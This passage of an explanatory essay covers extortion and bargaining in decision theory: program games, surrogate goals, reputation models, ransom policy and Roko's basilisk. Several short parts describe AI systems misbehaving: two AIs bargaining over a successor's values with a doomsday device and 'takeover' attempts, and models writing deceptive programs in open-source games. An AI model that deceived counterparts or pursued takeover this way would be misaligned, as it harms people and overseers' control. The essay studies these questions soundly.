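Payer can also wrongly conclude that refusing is safe. Suppose the blackmailer's program stays silent against Refuser but publishes against anyone else who doesn't pay. Payer tests the program on Refuser, finds that it stays silent, and so keeps the money. The blackmailer's program runs Payer, gets KEEP and publishes. Payer assumed that the program would respond to both agents' refusals in the same way. Testing the program on a copy of Payer altered to always keep the money wouldn't necessarily help, because the copy would have different code and the program could treat it differently too.

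*Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* explains why transparency helps more in the prisoner's dilemma than in bargaining. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection and only need a way to guarantee it. When people bargain, they disagree about which agreement to aim for, so according to the essay, better ways of making commitments are not guaranteed to prevent conflict.

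Duclaux and colleagues found a similar difference when they simulated evolution in populations of eight prisoner's dilemma programs, where programs that earned more became more common. The game had equilibria with full, partial and no cooperation, but every population ended up cooperating fully. With ten programs, 97.5% of populations did.

In the blackmail game, the result would depend more on the starting mix. Extorter profits on average only if fewer than one target in 1,001 submits Refuser. If more do, extorters become rarer. But as long as any extorters remain, refusers lose a thousand times as much as payers on average, so refusers become rarer too. If refusers disappear before extorters do, extortion spreads.

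### Submitting a program without a new decision theory

A CDT agent who chooses an action directly in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma defects. But if she can submit a program for her opponent to read, she can choose CliqueBot or FairBot, because the code she submits causally affects what the other program does. As *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions* points out, this doesn't require an acausal decision theory.

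The same goes for refusing threats. If a CDT agent expects the threatener to read her program and then decide whether to threaten her, she submits Refuser, because this causes him to leave her alone. Her program is a precommitment that the threatener can inspect.

She loses this reason to refuse if the threatener is working from an older copy of her code, as in retro blackmail. An FDT agent would still refuse, because the threatener's prediction depends logically on the agent's decision.

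Logical dependence could also link agents who exchange no code, such as the identical programs in the earlier prisoner's dilemma. But the essay argues that following the same decision theory isn't enough to create this link. Two agents who share a theory might describe the problem differently, pay attention to different evidence or use different computational shortcuts, and any of these differences could break the link between their choices. An agent who has the other's code can run it instead of relying on their similarity.

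The essay also doubts that agents who follow acausal theories would do better in practice, since a CDT agent who foresees a threat can precommit to refusing. An agent who adopts FDT only when the threat arrives needs further reason to think that the threatener had predicted the change.

### Making carried-out threats harmless

A target who can't prevent extortion may still be able to reduce the damage it does. In 2022, Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer proposed safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to how agents bargain that leave everyone at least as well off, whatever strategies they started with. The Center on Long-Term Risk, in its 2026 research agenda, defines them for programs. Let *p* be the list of programs the players would otherwise use, and let *f* be a way of changing them. Then *f* is a safe Pareto improvement over a set of possible lists *P* if

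*u*ᵢ(*f*(*p*)) ≥ *u*ᵢ(*p*)

for every player *i* and every *p* in *P*. The players don't have to know which *p* they would have used, or agree on what counts as a fair result.

One way to approximate this is a surrogate goal, an idea Tobias Baumann introduced in 2017. The target delegates her decisions to an agent and gives it an extra aim that doesn't matter to her, such as preventing the threatener from burning his own money. The threatener can then threaten to burn money instead of hurting her.

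In the letters game with a binding threat, the threatener demands $1,000, and publishing the letters would cost the target $5,000 and the threatener $200. Suppose the target's agent gives in to such threats 90% of the time, and responds the same way if the threatener instead threatens to burn a similar amount of his own money.

| Threat | Threatener's average result | Target's average result |
|---|---|---|
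| Publish the letters, at a cost to him of $200 | +$880 | −$1,400 |
| Burn $200 | +$880 | −$900 |
| Burn $190 | +$881 | −$900 |

If the threatener publishes after one threat in ten, the target loses $500 on average, and the surrogate goal prevents that entire loss. If her agent treats burning $190 as equivalent to publishing, the threatener is also $1 better off, so he has a reason to make the harmless threat.

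The target still pays $900 on average, so a surrogate goal is worse for the target than a refusal that would have prevented the threat. But refusers can also adopt a surrogate goal. If the mechanical blackmailer threatened to burn slightly less than $1,000,000 of his own money instead of publishing, the threats he made to refusers by mistake would cost them nothing.

Renegotiation, another kind of safe Pareto improvement, takes effect after bargaining fails. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) describes programs that replace a wasteful outcome with one that is better for both sides. In an example from the agenda, two AI systems are negotiating over whose values a more powerful successor should have. One demands a 50% share. The other demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if it doesn't get it. With renegotiation, they make the same demands,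 but when these clash, both programs propose that each side attempt a takeover without doomsday devices. Because the two proposals match, the systems carry them out, and they still fight but do less damage.

### What these improvements require

The threatener has to believe that the target's agent will respond to the harmless threat as it would to the harmful one. This is difficult because once he has made the harmless threat, the target would rather her agent refused it. In the letters example, if the agent gave in to the $190 threat less than about 89.9% of the time, the threatener would do better by threatening to publish. So if the target wants him to threaten to burn money instead, her agent must sometimes pay to stop him from burning it.

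Even if everyone would benefit from an improvement, they might not agree to it. Someone protected from the worst effects of conflict may demand more than before, much as insured people may take more risks. The Center on Long-Term Risk considers two conditions that could prevent this:

- Participation independence: an agent makes the same demands as it would if the other side had refused to take part.
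- Foreknowledge independence: an agent makes the same demands as it would if it had known beforehand that the other side would refuse.

An agent can meet the first condition without meeting the second. Suppose it demands 60% of a pie whether or not the other side takes part, but would have demanded only 50% if it had known in advance that the other side would refuse. Researchers disagree about whether the second, stricter condition is necessary. If it is, a target may need to adopt her surrogate goal before she decides what to demand or refuse, while she still has something to lose if a threat is carried out.

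The two sides might also insist on different improvements, which brings back the bargaining problem the improvements were meant to avoid. The 2024 paper, by Anthony DiGiovanni and colleagues, gives conditions under which each side prefers to take part and they settle on the same improvement. Neither then ends up worse off than if it had fully given in to the other's demands. But the proof assumes that the agents commit at the same time and can check how each other's programs would have responded to different commitments. It also assumes that agents don't expect taking part to bring harsher demands. According to the agenda, someone might make harsher demands after learning only that an agent uses such improvements, without examining its program in detail.

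Oesterheld has raised a more basic objection, which he calls a gap in the justification. An improvement on the strategy an agent would otherwise have used isn't necessarily better than every other available strategy. For example, a target deciding between paying and refusing could accept that a surrogate goal improves on paying and still prefer to refuse.

The agenda also warns that people could accidentally rule out these improvements. For example, developers might forbid an AI system to change its values without human approval. This seems sensible, but if a war had killed everyone who could give approval, the system couldn't adopt a surrogate goal. The Center doesn't claim that such accidents are likely. It expects advanced systems will probably use safe Pareto improvements anyway, but argues that the stakes justify making their use more likely.

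### Experiments with language models

Language models can play program games because they can write code and read an opponent's. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested how well leading models predict what programs will do, and had models write programs to play repeated games against each other. Some programs were cooperative, some were written only to maximize payoff, and some were deceptive, so being able to read each other's code didn't reliably lead the models to cooperate.

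In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tested surrogate goals in 101 scenarios they wrote, each with an ordinary threat and an equally expensive but harmless threat to burn money. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spread rumours about a restaurant owner unless he buys a listing in its directory. In the surrogate version, it threatens to burn its own money. The researchers sampled 20 responses per scenario and measured whether a model with a surrogate goal gave in to the harmless threat as often as the original model gave in to the ordinary one.

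The study compared simple instructions, fine-tuning (training the model further on examples) and a three-step method with a separate prompt for each step. In the three-step method, the model first checks whether the scenario contains a surrogate threat. If it does, the model rewrites it as an ordinary threat. The model then responds to the rewritten version. The last prompt doesn't mention surrogate goals, so the model can't refuse merely because the original threat was harmless.

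Fine-tuning and the three-step method matched the original behaviour about equally well, and both did much better than simple instructions. The three-step method had the fewest side effects, which the researchers measured using 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn but nobody was making a threat. By a rough estimate, the three-step method changed the models' choices by 1–5 percentage points and fine-tuning by about 9. Simple instructions changed them by just over 5 points when the models reasoned step by step, and by more than 10 when they didn't.

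The models, which included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, were old by 2026 standards. GPT-3.5 refused to rewrite so many threats that the three-step method produced usable responses in only 55 of the 101 scenarios.

In preliminary tests, some models almost never gave in to threats, while others gave in to pointless threats, such as a threat to spend money on baking pineapple pizzas, as often as to real ones. The researchers had to adjust the instructions to get varied responses to real threats and to discourage the models from giving in to pointless ones. The experiments therefore show that a model can learn to treat two threats alike, but not that it responds sensibly to either. They also tested only the target's side, so they don't show whether a threatener would trust the surrogate goal enough to threaten to burn money instead.

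## Refusing for the sake of reputation

Most people who refuse a threat do so because paying would lead others to try the same thing, which is a simpler reason than logical dependence. *Factors of extortion scenarios* suggests that this may be why so many people feel strongly that they shouldn't give in. If an extortionist demands $10,000 and paying him would attract more extortionists, paying costs the victim more than $10,000.

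A CDT agent can refuse a threat to protect its reputation, because this reason involves only ordinary causes and effects. Other people see the agent refuse, conclude that it will probably refuse again, and leave it alone. In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo says that even an agent who cares only about consequences won't hand its lunch money to a school bully if it expects this to invite much more bullying. However, in the simplest game-theoretic model of repeated threats, refusing doesn't deter anyone.

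### The chain-store paradox

The economist Reinhard Selten published the puzzle in 1978. A chain store has branches in 20 towns. In each town in turn, a local rival decides whether to open a shop. If the rival does, the chain can share the market or start a price war that hurts them both. Sharing is more profitable in that town, but a price war might scare off rivals in the other towns.

The chain faces the same choice as someone who expects a series of threats. Opening a shop corresponds to making a binding threat, sharing the market corresponds to paying, and a price war corresponds to refusing and suffering the harm. (The comparison concerns only the payoffs. A chain that starts price wars to keep out competitors is hardly a victim.)

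Soares and Fallenstein's virus story fits this pattern if 20 researchers can each release a virus in turn, and each knows how the AI system responded to the earlier ones. Paying costs the system $100 million each time, and refusing costs it $150 million. Refusing the first researcher costs $50 million more than paying, but paying the other 19 would cost $1.9 billion, so refusing early looks worthwhile.

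Backward induction gives the opposite answer. When the last researcher releases his virus, the system has nobody left to deter, so it pays. The 19th researcher knows that nothing the system does to him will change what the 20th does, so he expects the system to pay him as well. The same reasoning applies to the 18th researcher, and so on back to the first. The system pays all 20 and loses $2 billion.

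Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, find this strange because even if the chain had fought every rival so far, the next one would still be certain that the chain was about to share. Selten himself found it more natural to expect the chain to fight early rivals and share only near the end. Milgrom and Roberts trace the paradox to the assumption that the chain's preferences are common knowledge, which means that everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on. Under that assumption, no one can learn anything from the chain's past conduct.

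### A small chance of meeting a committed refuser

Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, restore deterrence by adding slight uncertainty about the target's preferences. Applied to threats, their model has the threateners assign a small probability *p* to the target being a committed refuser, who would rather refuse than pay even in a single round. An ordinary target prefers to pay in any single round and refuses only to deter others. Milgrom and Roberts instead allow a small chance that the chain store follows a fixed rule, such as fighting every rival, and reach similar results.

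Kreps and Wilson scale the payoffs so that a challenger gains *b* if the other side gives in and loses 1 − *b* if it fights. If a threatener gains *g* from a payment and loses *k* by carrying out the harm, then

*b* = *g*/(*g* + *k*).

He expects to profit from a threat only if the chance of refusal is below *b*. For the researcher, who stands to gain $100 million or lose $150 million, *b* is 0.4.

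In the last round, an ordinary target pays and a committed refuser doesn't, so the threatener makes no threat if *p* is greater than *b*.

With two rounds left, an ordinary target wants the last threatener to think she is a committed refuser. Suppose *p* is less than *b*. If ordinary targets always refused, the last threatener would learn nothing from a refusal and would threaten her anyway. If they always paid, a refusal would prove that she was committed, so an ordinary target would do better to refuse. In equilibrium, she refuses just often enough that a refusal raises the last threatener's estimate of the probability that she is committed from *p* to exactly *b*. By Bayes' rule, the total chance of a refusal must then be *p*/*b*. The earlier threatener stays away if this chance is greater than *b*, which means that *p* is greater than *b*².

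Each additional round multiplies the threshold by *b* again. With *n* rounds left, including the present one, the threatener stays away if

*p* > *b*ⁿ.

Suppose that *b* is 0.5 and *p* is 0.1%. With nine rounds left, *b*ⁿ is 0.195%, so the threatener goes ahead. With ten left, it is 0.098%, just below *p*, so he stays away. Kreps and Wilson write that the challenger stays out with "more than ten" rounds to go because an ordinary target would be certain to fight. That certainty requires at least eleven rounds, but with ten left an ordinary target would still refuse about 51% of the time, which is enough to make the threat unprofitable.

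The quantities translate to the virus story as follows.

| In Kreps and Wilson's model | In a series of threats | In the virus story |
|---|---|---|
| Challenger's gain if the other side gives in, *b* | *g*/(*g* + *k*) | 0.4 |
| Monopolist's gain from facing no challenge, compared with the extra cost of fighting, *a* | *c*/(*L* − *c*), where *c* is the demand and *L* the harm | 2 |
| Chance that the monopolist prefers to fight | Chance that the target is a committed refuser, *p* | 0.1% (assumed) |
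| Rounds left at which challengers stay out | Smallest *n* for which *b*ⁿ is below *p* | 8 |

With 20 researchers, the first 13 therefore leave the system alone. After that it may have to pay or refuse, and its expected loss is $700 million, the same as if it paid the last seven. The one-in-a-thousand chance that it is a committed refuser saves it $1.3 billion compared with paying all 20.

### When a reputation is worth the cost

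The threshold is exact only when *a* is above 1, that is, when the demand is more than half the harm. For smaller demands, Kreps and Wilson find that challengers still stay away if enough rounds remain, though play near the end becomes more complicated.

But an ordinary target gains from refusing only if it prevents enough later threats. Each refusal costs her *L* − *c* more than paying would, and each later threat it prevents saves her *c*. In the virus story, preventing one later threat more than covers the cost. In the letters game with a binding threat, where the demand is $1,000 and the harm is $5,000, a refusal has to prevent more than four. In mechanical blackmail, it has to prevent more than 999, and if the target values each round even 0.2% less than the one before, no number of later blackmailers is enough. Kokotajlo also warns that reputation can fail to protect an agent when the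 stakes are high or few others will hear what it did. Logical dependence, by contrast, can justify refusing a single mechanical blackmailer, as long as his false-alarm rate is below 0.1%.

Milgrom and Roberts also find that a reputation is more valuable when its owner expects to use it more often and cares more about the future. As the initial doubt about the chain shrinks towards zero, price wars become very rare, but the prospect of one still deters rivals.

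These results depend on what observers find believable. Kreps and Wilson describe another equilibrium in which fighting makes the monopolist look *less* likely to be tough, so the monopolist gives way. They exclude it because such beliefs seem implausible. They also suspect that a theorist could produce almost any result by choosing the right small uncertainty, and they think game theory doesn't help with that choice.

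Paul Milgrom pointed out to Kreps and Wilson that deterrence can survive even if every challenger knows the monopolist would rather give in, as long as they aren't sure that the others know. The monopolist may still fight to protect its reputation, so each challenger has reason to stay away.

### A record as a crude prediction

Milgrom and Roberts define a reputation as the beliefs that others hold about a player's unknown characteristics and use to predict what the player will do. A threatener who studies his target's record is therefore a predictor too. Her decision procedure produced each earlier refusal, and he tries to work out from those refusals what it will produce next.

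It is a crude method because the target gave her earlier answers in different circumstances, perhaps when other people were watching or many more threats were still to come. An ordinary target in Kreps and Wilson's model refuses in the early rounds but pays in the last one, so even a perfect record is a poor guide to how she will respond then. In the example with ten rounds left, a refusal raises the chance that she is a committed refuser only from 0.1% to about 0.2%, because ordinary targets also refuse about half the time. A threatener who could read her code would not need to extrapolate, because he could work out her answer to the threat he has in mind.

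A target who refuses for the sake of her reputation hopes to change the forecasts that threateners will make later, while one who refuses because of logical dependence is responding to a forecast that this threatener has already made. A CDT agent counts only the causal effect on later forecasts. An FDT agent counts that effect too, along with the logical dependence between her decision and the forecast already made.

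The two reasons both support refusing when an accurate predictor makes the threat and other potential threateners are watching. The table shows some cases in which only one of them does. Logical dependence supports refusing only if the false-alarm rate is below the break-even rate.

| Case | Does reputation support refusing? | Does logical dependence support refusing? |
|---|---|---|
| The target can pay in secret | No, if the secret is safe | Yes, if the threatener predicted her answer to this offer |
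| Both sides know this is the final encounter | No | Yes, if he predicted her answer |
| The target is a stranger with no record | Only if later threateners will hear about it | Yes, if he can predict her without a record |
| The threatener has read her code and nobody else is watching | No | Yes |
| The threatener sends everyone the same letter while others watch | Yes, if enough threats are still to come | No |

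Even in the final encounter, a target's reputation for refusing may deter the threatener from approaching her. Once he has made the threat, her reputation has failed to stop him, and there are no later encounters in which it could help her.

When a threatener has no record of how his target has behaved, much depends on what he uses instead. If he knows only that most people like her give in, he is threatening her because of her group's reputation, and refusing can protect her only by changing what later threateners believe about her or the group.

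### Paying in secret

A target who cares only about her reputation can pay secretly instead of refusing. Suppose that a public payment by the AI system would bring three more demands of $100 million each. Paying openly would cost it $400 million in total, so a CDT system would rather refuse and lose $150 million. If it can keep the payment secret, paying costs only $100 million.

The secret doesn't have to be perfectly safe. If *h* is the chance that the news gets out, paying costs the system an average of

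$100 million + *h* × $300 million.

This is less than $150 million as long as *h* is below one in six. A public vow never to give in has the same weakness. *Factors of extortion scenarios* notes that a vow makes giving in worse for the target, because she would lose her credibility, but she loses it only if people learn that she has broken her word.

Secret payment can work well against threateners who see only the public record. The system keeps its record of refusals, which deters most of them, and pays secretly on the rare occasions when one threatens it anyway. An FDT system could do the same, because if the threatener's forecast depends only on the record and secret payments never enter it, a willingness to pay secretly doesn't make threats more likely.

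A predictor defeats the plan because he can foresee that the system would pay if it received his demand along with his assurance of secrecy. He can also create the conditions for payment himself, by making the demand privately and keeping the chance of a leak below one in six. The system's record of public refusals won't deter him, because he knows that it covers only demands made in public.

The system then loses $100 million to every researcher who can predict it this well and offer it enough secrecy. A system that would refuse even in secret loses nothing, provided the researchers don't make mistakes. The first system can't get the same protection by refusing private demands only from researchers it suspects are good predictors, unless it can recognise them. A good predictor who can pass for someone who knows only the public record will still get his money.

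Even without a predictor, the target can't hide her payment from the threatener. He now knows that she pays, so he can return with another demand or pass her name on to others. Paying secretly is safest when the threatener will never come back and has no reason to tell anyone.

### Refusing to protect a record

Concern for reputation can also make a target refuse too often. In Kreps and Wilson's model, a single payment convinces all observers that the target is ordinary, and every later threatener makes a demand. Kreps and Wilson concede that they "loaded the deck" by making reputations so easy to destroy, and observe that this fragility makes reputations powerful.

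Suppose another 20 researchers are watching the AI system. If it pays the present one, all of them will release their viruses and it will pay them a total of $2 billion. If it refuses, they will leave it alone. The system should therefore accept any harm up to $2.1 billion rather than pay $100 million now.

To protect its reputation, an FDT system should refuse even if refusing could not have prevented the present threat. For example, a faulty program might have released the virus without using any forecast. If nobody were watching, an FDT system would pay, because its policy had no influence on the program. But onlookers may see that it paid without seeing that the circumstances were unusual. For the same reason, a target may have to reject a reasonable bargain that others could mistake for extortion. She could avoid these losses if she could show onlookers why she had paid, but then every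 target who gave in would have a reason to claim that her case was an exception.

### Threateners with reputations

A threatener can also have a reputation to protect. *Factors of extortion scenarios* gives the example of mafia members, who may gain respect and authority by carrying out their threats. Whether a threatener follows through affects how credible his later threats are. Making threats also has drawbacks for him, since other people may become less willing to cooperate or trade with him. The essay tentatively suggests that these drawbacks outweigh the benefits in most cases.

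In the earlier discussion of commitment, a threatener gained an advantage by binding himself where the target could see it. A reputation can give him the same advantage without binding him. In the letters game, publishing costs the threatener $200, so he wouldn't do it in a single encounter. But publishing is worth the cost if it persuades one later target to pay him $1,000.

Kreps and Wilson find that when both sides have reputations, the result is a game of Chicken. Suppose one threatener repeatedly faces one target. The target may be committed to refusing, and the threatener may be committed to threatening even someone who is certain to refuse. An ordinary target keeps refusing in the hope that the threatener will stop, and an ordinary threatener keeps threatening in the hope that the target will pay. In each round, each has a small chance of giving in, and both lose money until one does.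 Whoever gives in first reveals that they were bluffing.

Kreps and Wilson calculate who has the advantage in a version where the rounds follow each other continuously. Let *p* be the chance that the target is committed, and *w* the chance that the threatener is. If he receives whatever she pays, their condition for an even match becomes

*w* = *p*ˣ, where *x* = (*L* − *c*)/*k*.

The exponent compares the target's loss from each refusal, in excess of the demand, with the threatener's loss. If *w* is higher than this, an ordinary target can expect to do no better than if she paid every time. If *w* is lower, an ordinary threatener can expect no profit.

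In the virus story, *x* is 50/150, or one third. If researchers think there is a 0.1% chance that the system is a committed refuser, the system has the advantage unless it thinks there is more than a 10% chance that the researcher is committed. In the letters game, refusing costs the target an extra $4,000 and publishing costs the threatener only $200, so *x* is 20. Even if the threatener is 90% sure that the target is a committed refuser, he has the advantage as long as she thinks there is more than about a 12% chance that he is committed. A strong reputation is therefore a poor defence against someone who can do a lot of harm while losing little himself.

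The fight also requires both sides to expect future encounters. If a target faces many threateners who will each meet her only once, none of them has much reason to suffer losses to build a reputation. But a threatener who meets many different targets may find it worthwhile to take a large loss to make an example of one of them.

### Hostages and ransoms

Kidnapping can test whether refusal deters threats, because some governments pay ransoms and others say they never will. RAND's *Why the U.S. Swaps Prisoners but Doesn't Pay Ransom* (2014) traces the American policy to a president's answer to a question about hostages held by terrorists in Sudan. He said the government would not give in to blackmail. The terrorists heard his remarks on the news and, hours later, murdered two Americans and a Belgian official. His answer then became general policy.

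A RAND study from the 1970s found little correlation between governments' negotiating policies and later political kidnappings, although the argument for refusing concessions is that they encourage more kidnapping. The kidnappers gained publicity, spread alarm and threw governments into crisis even when nobody met their demands. Refusal deters people much less when they benefit from the kidnapping itself.

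*Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers* (Brandt, George and Sandler, 2016) reaches a different conclusion. Brandt, George and Sandler divided countries into three groups according to how often they made concessions, and used a statistical model that allows the rate of kidnapping to change at particular points in time. They estimate that terrorists' successes in negotiations encouraged 64% to 87% more kidnappings in 2001–2013, depending on the group of countries, and 26% to 57% more in 1978–2013.

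*To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?*, a study by the American think tank New America, compares hostages by nationality. By its count, kidnappers have not seized unusually many people from the countries that pay. Americans are the largest group, with 225 hostages since 2001, but that figure also depends on how many Americans live and work in dangerous places. Policy seems to matter more after the kidnapping. Of the hostages held by jihadist groups, 81% of those from the European Union went free, compared with 33% of the British and 25% of the Americans.

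These findings may be compatible. In its review of Joel Simon's book *We Want to Negotiate*, PopMatters reports that kidnappers mostly seize whoever is available and rarely check their victims' nationality first. If so, ransoms paid by some European governments could make kidnapping more attractive without putting Europeans at greater risk than Americans. Payments by some countries would raise the risk for citizens of all countries, and refusals would lower it for all. A refusing country would face a high false-alarm rate, because kidnappers learn its policy only after taking the hostage. The review adds that most empirical studies have found no deterrent effect from refusing concessions.

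Combining the two sets of figures gives a rough comparison of the policies. Suppose there would be 100 kidnappings if every government refused to pay and 164 to 187 if every government paid, in line with the 2001–2013 estimates. If 25% of hostages go free when governments refuse and 81% when they pay, about 75 hostages don't go free under refusal, compared with 31 to 36 under payment. So even if refusing deters many kidnappings, it might not save more hostages than paying ransoms does. But this calculation leaves out the ransoms themselves and whatever the kidnappers do with the money. It also assumes that the release rates result from policy, when they may partly reflect which groups took which hostages.

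It is also difficult to tell which countries really refuse. The American policy binds only the government, as Clendenin (2007) explains in *"No Concessions" With No Teeth*. Private organisations pay millions of dollars in ransoms every year, and many insurance companies sell cover for these payments. According to War on the Rocks, American presidents have also long worked with allies to satisfy hostage takers while officially maintaining that they make no concessions. In one hijacking, Israel released just under half of the prisoners concerned three days after the American hostages went free, and both governments denied any connection. Kidnappers who see through such denials are responding to what the target does in secret, so a study that classifies countries by their stated policies may be measuring the wrong thing.

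Changes over time are also hard to interpret. Kidnappings in Latin America declined as governments destroyed the groups responsible, often through brutal repression, according to HSToday. Embassy takeovers became rarer as governments fortified their embassies and, at about the same time, became less willing to meet demands. Force and better security may therefore have caused the declines that people credited to the no-concessions policy. Ransoms can also increase kidnapping by funding the kidnappers' operations, even if nobody learns that the target pays.

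Ransomware, malicious software that locks up a victim's data until the victim pays, presents many of the same problems. A law against paying could act as a precommitment for every organisation it covers, but it would protect them only if attackers checked who was covered before they struck and believed that those organisations would obey. Attackers who infect any computer they can reach would not check, like kidnappers who don't ask about nationality. A fall in reported payments would not show that a ban had worked, because victims might be paying secretly or restoring their data from better backups. A more useful test would be whether attacks on covered organisations fell by more than attacks on similar organisations that could still legally pay.

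## Threats from agents one never meets

Unlike a kidnapper or a ransomware gang, the supposed threatener in acausal extortion never contacts its target. It may be far away, not exist yet, or be only a possibility. The target infers its demand by working out what such an agent would want and what it would do to people who didn't comply. The threat can therefore work only on someone who models the threatener and then complies with the demand they infer. There are good reasons to think that no human is in that position. Raemon's *Worrying less about acausal extortion*, a guide for worried LessWrong readers, concludes that such threats don't work on humans.

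### Roko's argument

The best-known example comes from a July 2010 LessWrong post by a user called Roko. It concerned a powerful future AI system that would pursue what humanity would want on reflection, a goal Yudkowsky had named coherent extrapolated volition. Such a system could do much good, so by its own standard it should exist as soon as possible. Roko suggested that it might therefore have committed itself to punishing people who knew about risks to humanity's survival but didn't give all their disposable income to reducing them. People who foresaw the punishment would give more. He thought the system would particularly target people who had considered the argument, because they could better model the system.

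Alignment Forum's *Roko's basilisk* restates the argument with two agents, Alice and Bob, who live at different times. Bob, the later one, does things Alice likes if she has left him a large sum of money, and things she dislikes if she hasn't. Alice knows Bob's source code exactly and is certain he will exist, so she knows how he will respond without hearing from him. If Bob followed CDT, she could ignore him, because he would see no point in punishing a decision already in the past. But if Bob takes account of logical dependence, his choice is linked to Alice's accurate model of him, and he seems able to extort her. The program Payer gave in to Extorter in the same way, by running Extorter's code.

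Roko concluded that nobody should build an AI system of this kind, and he wasn't asking for donations. Rob Bensinger complains in *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko’s basilisk* (2015) that many websites reported the opposite without citing anyone who had used the argument to raise money. Other LessWrong users rejected the argument at once.

Yudkowsky, who founded the site, responded angrily, deleted the post and banned the subject for several years. Roko had mentioned that one person was having nightmares about the idea. Outsiders took the ban as a sign that LessWrong users believed the argument, and the ban stopped those users from explaining that they didn't. In 2014, *Slate* called the argument "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time". Yudkowsky later wrote that yelling at Roko had been foolish and that he had never thought the original scenario was right, but he had worried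 that some variant might work and saw no benefit to anyone in spreading such ideas.

### What such a threat would need

Acausal extortion could work only if all of these conditions held:

1. The target can predict the threatener well enough to know what it demands and whether it would carry out the harm.
2. The threatener's conduct depends on how the target actually responds.
3. Carrying out the harm serves the threatener's policy.
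4. No rival threatener makes the opposite demand.

Alice can predict Bob only because the example gives her his source code, and nobody has the code of an AI system that doesn't exist yet. Yudkowsky wrote in 2014 that nobody on Earth, himself included, knew enough to set themselves up for this kind of blackmail, even if they tried. Raemon would want at least a planet-sized brain before simulating an AI system in enough detail to make a specific deal with it.

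Someone who vaguely imagines a punishing AI has in effect invented a character. It punishes people because she imagines it that way, and would do so whatever any real system later decided. She is guessing what a real system would decide, whereas the two calculators in Paris and Tokyo both work out the same sum. Even a correct guess creates no link between her thinking and the real system's decision.

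The threatener's conduct can depend on the target's response only if the threatener works out how that particular person would have reacted to its policy. Nobody knows whether a future system could do this or would want to. But if it could, it would also discover that she had only been guessing what it was like, and that she would have acted the same way whatever policy it had chosen.

The condition about carrying out the harm fails for a similar reason. By the time the threatener exists, the target has already acted, so punishing her uses up resources and can't change what she did. An agent that chooses by policy might still punish her, but only if having that policy would have made people more likely to comply. Let *d* be the amount by which a real policy of punishment raises the chance that she complies, *g* the threatener's gain if she does, *s* the chance that she refuses anyway, and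 *k* the cost of punishing her. The policy is worth having only if

*dg* > *sk*.

A frightened person might comply, but that doesn't make *d* positive. If she would have been just as frightened of a system that was never going to punish anyone, *d* is zero, and punishing her is a waste however little effort it takes. Yudkowsky compares the extortionist to a player in the prisoner's dilemma who wants to be trusted and then defect. The extortionist would prefer people to believe in the punishment without having to carry it out. To rule this out, a target would need to know the extortionist well enough to tell whether it would really punish her.

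A reader of Raemon's guide asks whether a system might still punish people if doing so made them even slightly more likely to comply. If *g* were large enough, a small positive *d* would suffice, but *d* can't be positive without a link between the real policy and the target's picture of it. It could even be negative. According to Bensinger, one commenter told Roko that threats of torture would bring the institute working on such an AI an angry mob rather than more donations, and Roko replied that he was on the mob's side.

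His version has another problem, because the AI is supposed to act on humanity's considered values. Yudkowsky pointed out that torture and blackmail are contrary to those values, and thought it obvious that such a system would never use them.

Roko's argument seems to produce a definite demand only because it considers a single AI system. If one possible system would punish people for not helping to create it, another with different goals could punish them for helping. A target who doesn't know which systems will exist, or what goals they will have, has no particular demand to obey.

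### Three reasons not to comply

People who dismiss acausal extortion often run together three arguments that rest on different assumptions.

The argument for refusing is the same as with ordinary blackmailers. A threatener has nothing to gain from threatening someone who refuses. In his 2010 reply to Roko, Yudkowsky said there was an obvious equilibrium in which people accept acausal trades that benefit both sides and ignore all acausal blackmail. This argument doesn't depend on human ignorance, so refusing could protect even someone who modelled the threatener perfectly.

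Its main weakness is that the threatener might have made a commitment too, to punish anyone who refuses. According to the Alignment Forum, nobody has formally defined an equilibrium without blackmail. But a threatener benefits from such a commitment only if targets find out about it and give in, and a human can't inspect an agent she will never meet. The objection still holds among agents who can inspect each other.

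A worried reader who doubts that she is firm enough to refuse can still do so in this case by carrying on as she would have if she had never heard of the idea. This doesn't require a vow or unusual willpower.

According to the modelling argument, humans can't predict a threatener well enough to create the necessary dependence. If so, even someone who would give in is protected, because her giving in wouldn't be a response to anything the threatener had really decided. For people today, this argument is enough even if the other two fail.

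The best reply to this objection is that a detailed model may be unnecessary. Someone who can't predict a chess program's moves can still be fairly sure that it will give up a pawn to save its queen. The researcher Andrew Critch, quoted by Raemon, argues that distant civilisations would reach agreements through short arguments or proofs about each other, because nested simulations take much more computation. Perhaps a person could also reason about a threatener in general terms.

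She might conclude from general reasoning that an AI system would like people to help create it. But that reasoning doesn't suggest that the system would spend resources punishing people who couldn't tell whether it was going to, and the inequality above gives a reason to expect that it wouldn't. Critch's own account is about a whole society of distant civilisations, not extortion by a single powerful agent. He expects these civilisations to look for norms that many of them could accept, which he compares to moral philosophy, and he thinks they might refuse some kinds of trade altogether. Raemon finds this picture useful but says the question isn't settled, and that humans probably can't take part in any such society yet.

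The modelling argument also applies only to humans. One reader accepts it but worries that advanced AI systems, once they exist, might be able to model each other. Their designers would then have to rely mainly on the refusal argument, which has unsolved problems about commitment. Those problems are a subject for decision theory research, and they give nobody a reason to obey an imagined AI now.

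The conflict argument, that possible threateners would make incompatible demands, is the weakest on its own. Critics object that the demands needn't cancel out exactly. Suppose complying costs *c* and the harm is *L*, and let *q* be the chance of suffering the harm if she refuses and *q*′ the chance if she complies. Complying is worthwhile only if

(*q* − *q*′)*L* > *c*.

She needs some evidence that *q* and *q*′ differ and that the difference favours complying, even if *L* is so large that a tiny difference would seem to be enough. Her inability to rule out a threatener isn't such evidence, because she can't rule out its rivals either. If she chose by how frightening each possibility felt, she would obey whichever one she had heard about most often.

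The conflict argument therefore depends on the same ignorance as the modelling argument. Someone who knew enough about possible threateners to rank them might find that both arguments fail, leaving her with only the refusal argument.

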